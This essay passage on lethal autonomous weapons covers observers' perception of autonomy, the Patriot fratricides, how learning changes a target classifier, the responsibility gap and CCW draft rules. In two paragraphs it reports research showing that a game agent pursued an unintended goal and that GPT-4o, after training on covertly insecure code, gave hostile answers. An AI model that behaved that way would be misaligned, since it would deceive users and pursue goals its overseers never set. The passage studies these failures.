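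Suppose two radar-seeking munitions perform the same five functions without a person. Programmers wrote one munition's target profile by hand, and the other's comes from training on recorded signals. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on the task will give both the same *n*. Someone who thinks it depends on the user's understanding may give the trained munition a higher *n*, because even its engineers cannot easily explain the numbers it uses. For Taddeo and Blanchard, autonomy depends on whether each munition can change its own internal states and perhaps its rules, and a trained model that is frozen may do no more of this than a handwritten profile. People who hold these three views could therefore disagree about *n* even if they agree on the rest of the definition.

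Lundgren and Wood's explanation of the module makes this more likely. In the same passage as the level of autonomy, they ask which internal states a system can change by itself and whether it can rewrite its programming or goals. These questions are very close to the criteria they rejected when Taddeo and Blanchard included them in the definition itself. Making the criteria optional is an improvement, because a weapon that lacks these abilities can still count as autonomous, but the dispute over them remains unsettled and is now about *n*.

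If *n* measures only how much the machine does without a person, it adds little to the list of functions. Targeting either involves a person or it doesn't, and the definition already states which. The list leaves out only whether someone can step in while the machine is performing a function, and that is easier to state in words than as a number.

A drafter could therefore drop *n* and state directly what it was meant to cover. For the Harpy, the definition could state that nobody takes part in the attack after launch, and that the munition compares each signal with a profile that does not change in flight. People who disagree about the meaning of "autonomous" could check and accept both statements.

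## Does not understanding a machine make it seem autonomous?

The argument that autonomy lies in the observer depends on the psychological claim that people who don't understand how a machine works see its actions as choices. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human minds to animals, gods and machines. Few of them measure whether people consider a machine autonomous. Other evidence comes from accidents involving aircraft and missile batteries, in which trained people misjudged machines they used in their jobs.

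### Mind, agency and autonomy

Psychologists often distinguish two kinds of mental capacity that people perceive in things: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews the results for machines. In the original work by Gray and colleagues, people placed a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, and its experience near that of a dead person. In a later study, respondents rated every robot as having less agency than a frog.

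Agency in this sense differs from what engineers mean by autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the wide sense because it finds its way around a flat alone, but an owner who knows this may still think it has no mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) distinguishes the two ideas, and predicts that getting people to think of an AI system as autonomous will make them see more mind in it. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a similar "autonomy hypothesis", in which an unpredictable robot seems more autonomous and observers then credit it with other human traits, because autonomy is typical of human beings. Most experiments measure only whether people attribute a mind or other human traits to a machine, so a high score for mind is indirect evidence that the machine seemed autonomous.

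How researchers ask also matters. According to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), what people say outright about a machine's mind can differ from what is suggested by indirect measures, such as their predictions of its behaviour. It adds that people tend to explain machines by attributing minds to them, especially when they have a lot else to think about.

### Gadgets with a mind of their own

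The experiments in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) come closest to testing the claim. The researchers suspected that people anthropomorphise partly because they want to understand, predict and control what is around them. In one experiment, 32 people at a university read about 30 robotic gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. The researchers asked everyone to take the questions literally.

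Participants then rated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7, how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The table includes this result and those of the other five experiments.

| Experiment | People | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | 49 and 63 students | How often the computer had problems | More problems went with seeing a mind (*r* = .52) or beliefs and desires (*r* = .34) |
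| Gadgets | 32 | Description as predictable or unpredictable | Mind 2.02 for unpredictable, 1.69 for predictable (scale 1–7) |
| Gadgets, in a brain scanner | 23 | The same | Mind 2.73 and 1.58 (scale 1–5) |
| Robot answering questions | 55 museum visitors | Share of "yes" answers | Mind 1.87 at half "yes", 1.57 at mostly "yes", 1.26 at mostly "no" (scale 1–5) |
| Filmed robot | 63 | Payment for predicting its actions | Mind 2.20 with payment, 1.65 without (scale 1–7) |
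| Essays | 42 | Instruction to describe a thing as human or objectively | Felt understanding and predictability 0.13 and −0.13 (standardised) |

The gadget result is statistically significant (*p* = .002), but the effect is smaller than it appears in the original article. Waytz and colleagues report an effect size *d* of 1.03, which researchers would normally call large. The statistic *d* is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, and the two usual ways of calculating it from their figures give lower values. Dividing by the spread of ratings between people gives about 0.33, and dividing by the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings gives about 0.61. Both averages are also close to the bottom of the scale, so participants still tended to deny that the erratic gadgets had minds, though slightly less firmly than they did for the predictable ones.

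The descriptions also changed how much control people seemed to have over a gadget, as well as how predictable it was. To check that the descriptions had worked, the experimenters asked how much control people would have over each gadget, and the answers averaged 5.11 for the predictable ones and 2.85 for the others. The first Clocky has a setting that its owner can choose and the second doesn't, so they are different machines. Participants who saw more mind in the second may simply have noticed that its owner couldn't control it. To support the argument about observers, an experiment would have to compare people who know different amounts about the same machine.

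The scanner experiment used the same descriptions, so it shares this problem. It was meant to test whether people mean it literally when they say a gadget has a mind. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active while participants rated the unpredictable gadgets. This region at the front of the brain is active when people think about other minds, but it has other functions too, including processing rewards and errors of prediction. Waytz and colleagues therefore looked at which other regions were active at the same time, and found a network that other studies have linked to thinking about minds. But the same network is active when people are at rest, and before entering the scanner, participants had to memorize which gadgets counted as unpredictable. The scans make it harder to dismiss the ratings as a figure of speech, though they don't show what anyone was thinking.

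In the museum experiment, everyone got the same description of the machine. Visitors to a science museum in Chicago asked ten yes-or-no questions of what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers came in random order, and only the number of "yes" answers varied between groups, at two, five or eight out of ten. Visitors saw more mind in the robot that answered "yes" five times than in the other two taken together. In separate comparisons, the difference was reliable only between that robot and the one that mostly answered "no".

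A robot that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer, by the measure used for the radar-hunting munition. If it gives one answer 80 per cent of the time, about 0.72 bits remain, whichever answer that is. The mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" robots were therefore equally regular, but visitors rated the mostly-"no" robot as more predictable (3.79 against 2.88 out of 5). Waytz and colleagues guess that "no" happened to suit the visitors' questions better. Ratings of mind followed how predictable the robot felt, which depended on more than how regular its answers were.

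Visitors also rated how well they could understand the robot's thought process. These ratings did not differ reliably between the groups and barely correlated with how predictable the robot seemed (*r* = .038). Waytz and colleagues suggest that some visitors may have misunderstood the question. Taken at face value, the result counts against the idea that people see a mind in a machine because they don't understand it, since visitors saw more mind in one robot than in another without feeling they understood it any less.

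The groups in the experiment with the filmed robot did not differ in knowledge either. All 63 participants watched the same six clips, each of which stopped before the robot had finished its action, and read the same two possible endings. Half had to predict the ending and earned a dollar for each correct answer, which gave them more reason to care what the robot would do. They saw more mind in the robot than the other half did (*d* = .56). This fits *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which treats anxiety about uncertainty and the perceived importance of predicting as separate influences.

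In the essay experiment, participants who were told to write about a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock or some moving shapes as if their subject were human afterwards felt better able to understand and predict it than those who had described it objectively. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* suggests that this may happen because people who credit a thing with goals assume that it will behave rationally and consistently. A person who is baffled by a machine may therefore decide that it has a mind of its own and then feel that they understand it, whereas the argument about observers assumes that they still feel baffled.

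### Explanations and behaviour

Most of these experiments changed how predictable a machine seemed, and none taught people how it worked. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) came closer in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*. They introduced 144 children aged eight and nine to Nao, a small humanoid robot, and told some of them that it lacked human intelligence, self-consciousness and emotions. These children saw the robot as less alive and less human, and trusted it less. But they had learned what the robot lacked rather than how it worked, so they may have been repeating what the experimenters had told them. Earlier research cited in the paper is a closer test of the claim and counts against it, since telling children about a robot's mechanical nature had not made it seem less human.

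An offer that makes no sense can have the opposite effect. In a 2026 experiment by Vonasch and co-authors, people read about a person or one of five robots offering them a free parking space. In one version, the agent added ten dollars without giving a reason. Readers attributed more mind to the agent that offered the money. The behaviour was clear and only the reason was missing, which suggests that not knowing why an agent does something can matter, as well as not knowing what it is doing. However, the extra money was also surprising, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of surprise from that of the missing reason.

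A machine's behaviour affects how people judge it, even when they know equally little about each machine. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (2026) showed 80 people five-second videos of a robot running into a cardboard cube. In some the robot pushed the cube along, and in others it stopped on contact. The robot that pushed the cube scored about 67 for causing things to happen, against about 37 for the one that stopped. The robot that stopped scored higher for sensitivity to its surroundings, 59 against 40. The viewers had no explanation of either robot's program, so the difference came from what they saw.

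Ratings of agency are also a poor guide to whom people hold responsible. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants played a game for money against a person, a robot or a computer. Those who afterwards rated the robot higher on agency were less likely to see it as the cause of a disappointing payout, while those who rated it higher on experience held it more responsible.

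### Knowing what and knowing why

In these experiments, people may be unable to predict what a machine will do or to understand why it does it. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes this distinction for military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can grasp its reasons. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also lists predictability and understandability as separate parts of what governments mean when they ask for transparency.

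Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, gives everyday examples of prediction without understanding and of understanding without full prediction. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, although he may not know why. He also trusts his wife, who sometimes surprises him, because he knows her beliefs and values.

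Weapons can differ in the same way. Suppose engineers test a frozen image-recognition model on thousands of pictures of one type of tank in one desert, and it identifies nearly all of them. A crew using it against those tanks in that desert can predict fairly well what it will do, though nobody can explain what its learned numbers stand for. A torpedo that steers towards the loudest propeller follows a simple rule, but its crew may not know which ship in a convoy will be the loudest when it arrives. Article 36 wants commanders to understand what falls within a weapon's target profile and what its effects will be, and says they need not be programmers to do so.

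Danks ties autonomy more closely to prediction than to understanding. In his view, all definitions of autonomy require that a system make substantive decisions of its own, and can therefore act unexpectedly, so he asks in what sense a highly predictable self-driving car would be more than automatic. The Pentagon's definition, however, does not require unpredictability, since a weapon can select and engage targets by itself exactly as expected.

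His example of a ball rolling into the road is more useful. A human driver slows down in case a child is running after the ball, and passengers in a self-driving car may expect it to do the same. But the car might detect only an obstacle and swerve around it without braking. The passengers would have predicted wrongly because they thought they understood the car, having imagined it thinking as they would. Participants in the essay experiment felt they understood a thing better after describing it as human, but nobody checked whether they could predict it better.

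### Losing track of the mode

Pilots know far more about their aircraft than museum visitors know about Asimo, but the aircraft still sometimes surprise them. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described the problem in *Automation Surprises* (1997), a chapter in a handbook of human factors. Modern flight computers have many modes, and the same entry on a control panel can mean different things in different modes. Some modes also change without a direct command, such as when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. When pilots lose track of the mode, the aircraft does something they don't expect. Researchers often cite the questions pilots ask at such moments: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

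In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended far too steeply and crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. French investigators thought the crew had probably either confused two descent modes or entered the wrong value. In one mode, 3.3 means a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. In the other, 33 means 3,300 feet a minute. If the crew confused the modes, the autopilot did what its rules required.

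In terms of the earlier model, such a pilot knows the rule *g*, which determines what the machine does, but is wrong about the machine's internal state. Being wrong about the state is different from being uncertain about it. A pilot who is 99 per cent sure of the mode has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. If the aircraft then does what the pilot thought had a 1 per cent chance, that event carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, of surprise. The participants who read about Clocky expected it to behave erratically, whereas the pilot expected the aircraft to follow a regular pattern but was wrong about which one, so evidence about those participants may not apply to the pilot.

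The pilots' questions sound like questions about somebody with a mind, but they are also the natural way to ask about any machine that moves by itself. A pilot who asks why the autopilot is climbing usually wants to know which mode it is in. Once the pilot knows the mode, the aircraft is no longer puzzling, though the autopilot is still flying it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them. They checked for a signal identifying the object as friendly, received none, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

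The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004. The computer's criteria for anti-radar missiles were very broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's flight met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

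The inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors. "Autonomous" here meant that the battery was working without its normal links to battalion headquarters, which might have given it a better picture of the airspace. The word did not refer to how well the soldiers understood their computer.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic-missile track had appeared on the display, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness. Nobody ordered the system to fire, but it was in automatic firing mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready. On this account, the shootdown was an automation surprise, because the soldiers thought they were only preparing for a shot when they removed the last obstacle to firing.

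In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also blamed unreliable identification of friendly aircraft and a poor shared picture of the airspace, and recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, stressed that the crews trusted the automation uncritically.

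These findings support only part of the claim about incomprehension. The crews did misunderstand what their system's output meant or what it was about to do, but nothing in the findings suggests that they thought the Patriot was making its own decisions. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado accepted the computer's classification as fact, much as a driver believes a fuel gauge. Their incomplete understanding led them to trust the machine too much, which is a different error from thinking it makes choices, and probably a more dangerous one.

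### From appearance to property

The experiments make it plausible that people see a little more mind in a machine they can't predict or control. They are weaker evidence that not understanding a machine has this effect by itself, and weaker still that it leads people to call the machine autonomous in the engineers' sense. Most of the direct evidence comes from small samples studied by one research team, which asked about free will and consciousness. Those are closer to the philosophers' idea of autonomy than to the engineers'.

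Even much better evidence of this kind could not show that autonomy is only an appearance. An experiment that changes only what people know about a machine can measure only the observer's contribution to the judgment. To measure the machine's contribution, researchers have to change the machine while keeping people's knowledge the same, as with the robot and the cardboard cube. The comparison of robots in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* also suggests that the machine itself affects the judgment. People credited the least agency to Beam, a video screen on wheels that a distant person drives, perhaps because somebody else was in control.

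The second Patriot shootdown shows why this matters outside the laboratory. If the officer had remembered the firing mode, he could have foreseen the launch and perhaps prevented it by leaving the launchers on standby. But in that mode the system fired without an order or approval, whether or not anyone expected it to.

A better experiment would vary both what the machine does and whether people understand how it works. Researchers could describe one munition that finds its own target radar and another whose operator picks the radar, explain the program to half of the participants, and ask whether each munition is autonomous, separately from whether it has a mind. If people call a machine autonomous because they don't understand it, those who have read the explanation should call neither munition autonomous. If they judge by the task, they should still call the first one autonomous.

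## Does learning take a machine beyond its programmed decisions?

An engineer can explain the radar-hunting munition's program because a programmer wrote its rule. The trained munition recognises a tank using numbers that a training procedure produced from examples. People often call such a weapon autonomous because no person wrote its rule, so the machine seems to have gone beyond what people programmed it to do. To judge whether it has, we need to know who or what fixed the rule, when, and who could have foreseen a particular result.

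### Written rules, frozen models and learning in use

When a programmer writes a rule by hand, she determines the machine's response to every possible input, including those she hasn't thought of, before anyone uses the machine.

With a frozen model, people choose the training examples, the labels, the form of the rule and the procedure that adjusts it. The procedure then sets the rule's numerical values. Once in use, the model is as fixed as a written rule, and it always gives the same image the same score unless engineers have added some randomness. But people may never have considered how the model should respond to that kind of image.

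Learning in use continues after deployment. An email filter learns this way if it adjusts its values whenever its owner marks a message as junk. The rule it applies depends on what its owner has already marked, so two copies of the same filter can treat the same message differently.

A machine can surprise people without learning in use, so a surprising action does not show that the machine changed its rule. Danks gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which won the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made. The version that played had finished training before the match. Danks sees such surprises as one reason to build autonomous systems, because an unexpected action may be the right one.

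### A classifier with three numbers

A small invented example shows how learning can change a rule. Suppose that a munition's sensor gives every vehicle two readings between 0 and 1, one for radar emissions and one for heat. The classifier computes

score = *w*₁ × radar + *w*₂ × heat + *b*

and treats the vehicle as a target if the score is above 0. The programmer starts with *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −1.5, so the two readings have to add up to more than 1.5. A tractor with a radar reading of 0.3 and a heat reading of 0.9 would score −0.3, so it would not be a target.

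The machine then meets a vehicle that carries a radar, with readings of 0.8 and 0.4. This vehicle also scores −0.3, but a person labels it "target", so the machine has missed one. The correction procedure is essentially the one that Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s for his perceptron, an early learning machine. After a miss, it multiplies each reading by a learning rate, here 0.5, and adds the result to the matching weight. It also adds the learning rate to *b*. After a false alarm it subtracts the same amounts. The new values are

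*w*₁ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4

*w*₂ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2

*b* = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0

The radar vehicle now scores 0.6, as the person intended. But the tractor would score 1.4 × 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.9 − 1.0 = 0.5, so it has also become a target, even though nobody wrote that rule or showed the machine a tractor.

The tractor's status changed because a correction for one vehicle shifts the scores of all the others. This correction changed each vehicle's score by

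0.5 × (0.8 × radar + 0.4 × heat + 1)

The tractor's score rose by 0.8. The change in *b* accounts for 0.5 of that and would have been the same for any object. Since no reading is negative, labelling one vehicle raised the score of every object on the battlefield by at least 0.5.

Suppose the machine then meets the tractor, and a person labels it "not a target". After this second correction, the machine no longer classifies the tractor as a target, but it again fails to classify the radar vehicle as one. If people keep correcting whichever vehicle the machine gets wrong, it needs eight corrections in all, four for each vehicle, before it gets both right.

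| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *b* | Tractor's score | Radar vehicle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As programmed | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| After one correction | 1.4 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After two corrections | 1.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −0.45 | −0.2 |
| After eight corrections | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The final rule selects anything with a radar reading above 0.75 and ignores heat, although nobody decided that heat was irrelevant. Consider a missile launcher with a radar reading of 0.6 and a heat reading of 1.0. The original rule would have selected it with a score of 0.1, but the final rule gives it a score of −0.3, so the machine would miss it.

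The order of events matters too. If the machine had encountered the tractor before the radar vehicle, it would have classified the tractor correctly and changed nothing. The radar vehicle would then have caused a correction that made the tractor a target. When the same two labelled vehicles appear in the opposite order, the tractor is not a target.

The same arithmetic can describe all three kinds of machine. A machine with a written rule keeps the values 1, 1 and −1.5. If the model is frozen, engineers correct the values in the laboratory and ship the munition with 1.4, 1.2 and −1.0. If the munition learns in use, it leaves the factory with the original values and changes them in the field.

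| Machine | Who or what fixed the rule | When | Who could have foreseen the tractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A programmer | Before deployment | Anyone with the rule and the tractor's readings |
| Frozen model | A procedure, from examples that people chose | During training | Anyone with the final values and the readings |
| Learning in use | The same procedure, from events in the field | Again at each correction | Only someone who also knew the corrections so far, or the current values |

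A real recognition model may have millions of values instead of three. An engineer can still find the score of any one image by running it through the model, but cannot tell from the values which other objects the model will treat as tanks.

### Two readings of the same correction

There is a good case that the machine has gone beyond its programmed decisions. Under the programmer's rule, the tractor was not a target, but the machine now applies a rule that makes it one. The person who labelled the radar vehicle did not decide anything about tractors either. If a programmed decision is a response that some person chose, the machine's response to the tractor is not a programmed decision.

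One can equally say that the machine followed its program one level up, because the correction procedure was part of the program from the start and never changed. Any copy with the same starting values and the same labelled vehicle would have arrived at 1.4, 1.2 and −1.0, and an engineer could have worked out the consequences for tractors by hand. Menace, the matchbox machine, looks this way to someone who can read its instructions. This reading also fits Taddeo and Blanchard's view that a network's weights are part of its internal state. On that view, the ability to change rules is a further, optional feature.

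The numbers are the same under both readings, which differ over whether "program" means the rule that sorts vehicles or the procedure that adjusts the rule. Under the second reading, no machine could ever go beyond its program, because a machine can change one procedure only by following another. This is a weakness, since saying that a particular machine had not gone beyond its program would then tell us nothing about it.

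The first reading also needs care. Turning a thermostat's dial replaces the factory setting, but nobody thinks this takes the thermostat beyond its makers' decisions. A person chose that new setting, whereas the person who labelled the radar vehicle chose nothing about tractors. A machine that follows a program can therefore learn a particular response that nobody decided on.

Written rules can also produce results their programmer never considered. The programmer who required the readings to add up to more than 1.5 may never have thought of a burning bus with a powerful radio. But she could have worked out from her rule what it implied for buses, and she could rely on the answer staying the same. Working this out is harder with a frozen model, and if the model keeps learning in use, its answer may change. Learning takes the machine further from anyone's decisions about particular cases,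 though the difference is one of degree.

### Learned rules in games, language models and aircraft

A classifier with three values is easy to trick, so it matters whether larger systems also learn rules that nobody intended. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained software agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a procedure strengthens those that lead to a reward. In one experiment the agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

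The researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but running to the end of a level always earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the error much less common. The agent was no longer learning when they tested it, so the unintended rule did not depend on learning during use. Tests with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the rule.

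Those were small networks in a simple game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explained in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why ordinary training can leave such errors in place. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end gets an average reward of 0.999 out of 1, so a procedure that improves the average has almost nothing left to correct. In the remaining level, however, the agent's regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, is as large as it can be. The researchers proved that training for the smallest worst-case regret rules out this kind of error in their formal setting, while training for the average does not. In their grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

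An experiment with a language model resembles the tractor case more closely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on one kind of case had changed its responses to another. This shows that the effect is not limited to three-number machines, although an experiment on conversation cannot show how often a target classifier would go wrong.

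Learned control also works well enough for fast aircraft. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. In December 2022, software agents produced by machine learning flew it for the first time, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they flew it in close-range practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024 but did not say which aircraft won. It said that the team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

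DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the work to combat beyond visual range. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's Centaur software on a Gripen E fighter in practice fights of that kind. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire.

These flights are good evidence that a learned rule can control an aircraft in conditions too fast and varied for a short list of instructions. They provide no evidence about learning during use, because the X-62A's agents learned in simulators. The engineers changed the software between flights, so they knew which version they were testing each time.

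### The responsibility gap

If nobody decided that tractors were targets, it is unclear who is responsible when the munition destroys one. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, raised this problem for learning machines in general. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about what was happening, and had enough control over it, to have acted differently. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition as long as the machine works as the manual describes. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. But Matthias argued that once a machine learns from its surroundings, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

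The main reply is that people made the choices that led to the result. In the invented case, somebody chose two sensors that have trouble telling a hot tractor from a radar vehicle, set the learning rate at 0.5 and left tractors out of the tests. A commander then launched the munition over farmland with its learning switched on. All of them could have known that they couldn't predict what it would strike. Driving at night without headlights is wrong for the same reason, even though the driver doesn't know what is on the road.

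States have adopted much the same reply. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the CCW's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), states that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the weapons' life cycle, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It adds that the law of war imposes obligations on people and states, not on machines.

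The reply is right about who is responsible, but the commander is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk with farmers' lives, not for choosing to attack a farmer. This matters in criminal law because many war crimes require intent or knowledge. The blame may also be divided among so many people that nobody bears much of it. If everyone took proper care and the machine still learned to attack tractors, perhaps nobody is to blame, although the state can still owe compensation. The same is sometimes true of ordinary machines, as when a part fails from a flaw that no inspection could have found.

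Matthias therefore identified a real responsibility gap, but a narrower one than his argument implies. It is narrowest for a frozen model, because someone can test and approve the exact parameter values that will be used in battle. If the machine keeps learning during use, the person who approves it has seen only its starting values.

### China's evolution criterion

China's proposal for a ban treats learning in use as one mark of an unacceptable weapon. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable ones, similar to those in China's 2018 definition. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, is indiscriminate, and evolves, meaning that it learns by itself through interaction with its environment and expands its functions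 and capabilities beyond human expectations.

A frozen model cannot meet this criterion, even if nobody understands it, because it does not learn after deployment. The munition that learned about tractors in the field might meet it, but its function is still to sort vehicles, and whether sorting them differently expands that function is debatable. Because the criterion refers to expectations, the answer also depends on whose expectations count. The tractor's new score would surprise the labeller but not an engineer who had done the arithmetic.

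On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A state could then keep a weapon that learns without limit out of the class by adding an off switch. Unlimited learning is a real danger, but a criterion that applies only in combination with the other four would restrain almost no one.

### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Not every state has joined the protocol. But according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the CCW expert group in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have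 effective review procedures while some inside it have none. He thought review especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not entirely understand.

A reviewer's test results describe the weapon as it was on the day of the test. Suppose testers drive a tractor past the munition and record a score of −0.3. After the single correction in the field, the munition no longer gives the tractor that score, though its parts and its correction procedure have not changed. The reviewer would have to examine every rule the munition might learn as well as the rule it has. If there are ten possible corrections at each step, ten steps allow ten billion different histories. Many of these would lead to similar rules, but the reviewer cannot know that without further argument.

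The law does not demand perfect foresight, a point Singapore's delegate made at another sitting the same week, according to the United Nations transcript. The legal standard is forward-looking, and a reviewer assesses a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use. This standard is easier to apply to a frozen model that makes occasional errors at a known rate than to a weapon that learns in use, because learning changes the weapon's expected performance.

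Lundgren and Wood conclude that weapons which learn in real time and may alter their own program almost certainly cannot go through the testing and verification that armed forces need before fielding them. Their conclusion is fair for unrestricted learning but too strong for all learning, because a reviewer can sometimes check a limit on the learning instead of its results.

In the invented example, one correction at a learning rate of *r* gives the radar vehicle a score of −0.3 + 1.8*r* and the tractor a score of −0.3 + 1.6*r*. Any rate above about 0.167 and up to 0.1875 makes the radar vehicle a target but not the tractor. At a rate of 0.18, the scores are 0.024 and −0.012. The margin is tiny, and a further correction for another missed vehicle would make the tractor a target.

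A written rule outside the part that learns sets a firmer limit. If the munition may never attack anything with a radar reading below 0.5, the tractor is safe however learning changes the weights, and a reviewer needs to confirm this only once. But the rule protects only against errors that somebody anticipated. It would not protect a civilian vehicle with a strong radar of its own, such as a mobile weather station.

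States could also review the weapon again whenever it changes. Under the December draft, they should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. When the group discussed a later draft in September, the UK's delegate proposed a "material" impact as the threshold because that standard is more familiar in legal review, according to the United Nations transcript. She also explained that "traceable", in technical use, means that people can reconstruct a system's data and decision logic over its life, and she thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability. For a weapon that learns, however, traceability adds to explainability. An investigator who could explain the score of 0.5 from the current weights would still need a log of the corrections to find out why the weights had changed.

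Repeated review does not work when a weapon learns during an attack. The first correction in the example clearly had a material effect, since it added tractors to the targets, but no lawyer can review a munition in flight. A force could instead freeze the model for each mission, let it learn between missions, and test the new version before using it. This is close to how engineers worked on the X-62A. But the weapon could not then adapt to the enemy during a fight, and that ability is presumably why a force would want it to learn in use.

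### The draft clause on real-time learning

Under the December draft's measures for human judgement and control, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still permit some learning during a mission. A weapon could learn to fly more steadily in a crosswind, for example, as long as the mission stayed as people had set it.

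How much the clause restricts depends on what counts as a mission parameter, which the draft does not define. The preceding measure mentions types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. Suppose an officer orders the munition to attack radar vehicles within a certain valley for one hour. After the correction, the order is the same, but the munition now also selects tractors. On a narrow interpretation, no mission parameter has changed, but on a broader one the machine has modified its mission, because the type of target is a parameter and the learned weights determine it in practice. The broader interpretation makes much better sense of the clause, since almost any restriction on targets could fail if learning can change what the weapon classifies as a radar vehicle.

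"Significantly" is also open to dispute. The correction changed *b* by only half a unit, but it could lead the weapon to kill a farmer. A sensible test would be based on how the weapon's targets change rather than how much its numbers change. Another provision of the December draft gives some protection where the clause fails, by prohibiting the use of these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires.

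The group revised the text several times in 2026. In August, the ICRC urged states, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to keep all four detailed measures on human judgement and control in the July draft, along with requirements that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September the chair introduced another version, which replaced vaguer words such as "substantially" with "material". According to the United Nations transcript of that sitting, he mentioned the change in connection with paragraph 37(d), which was probably an earlier number for the clause on mission parameters. If so, the clause's threshold became a "material" modification.

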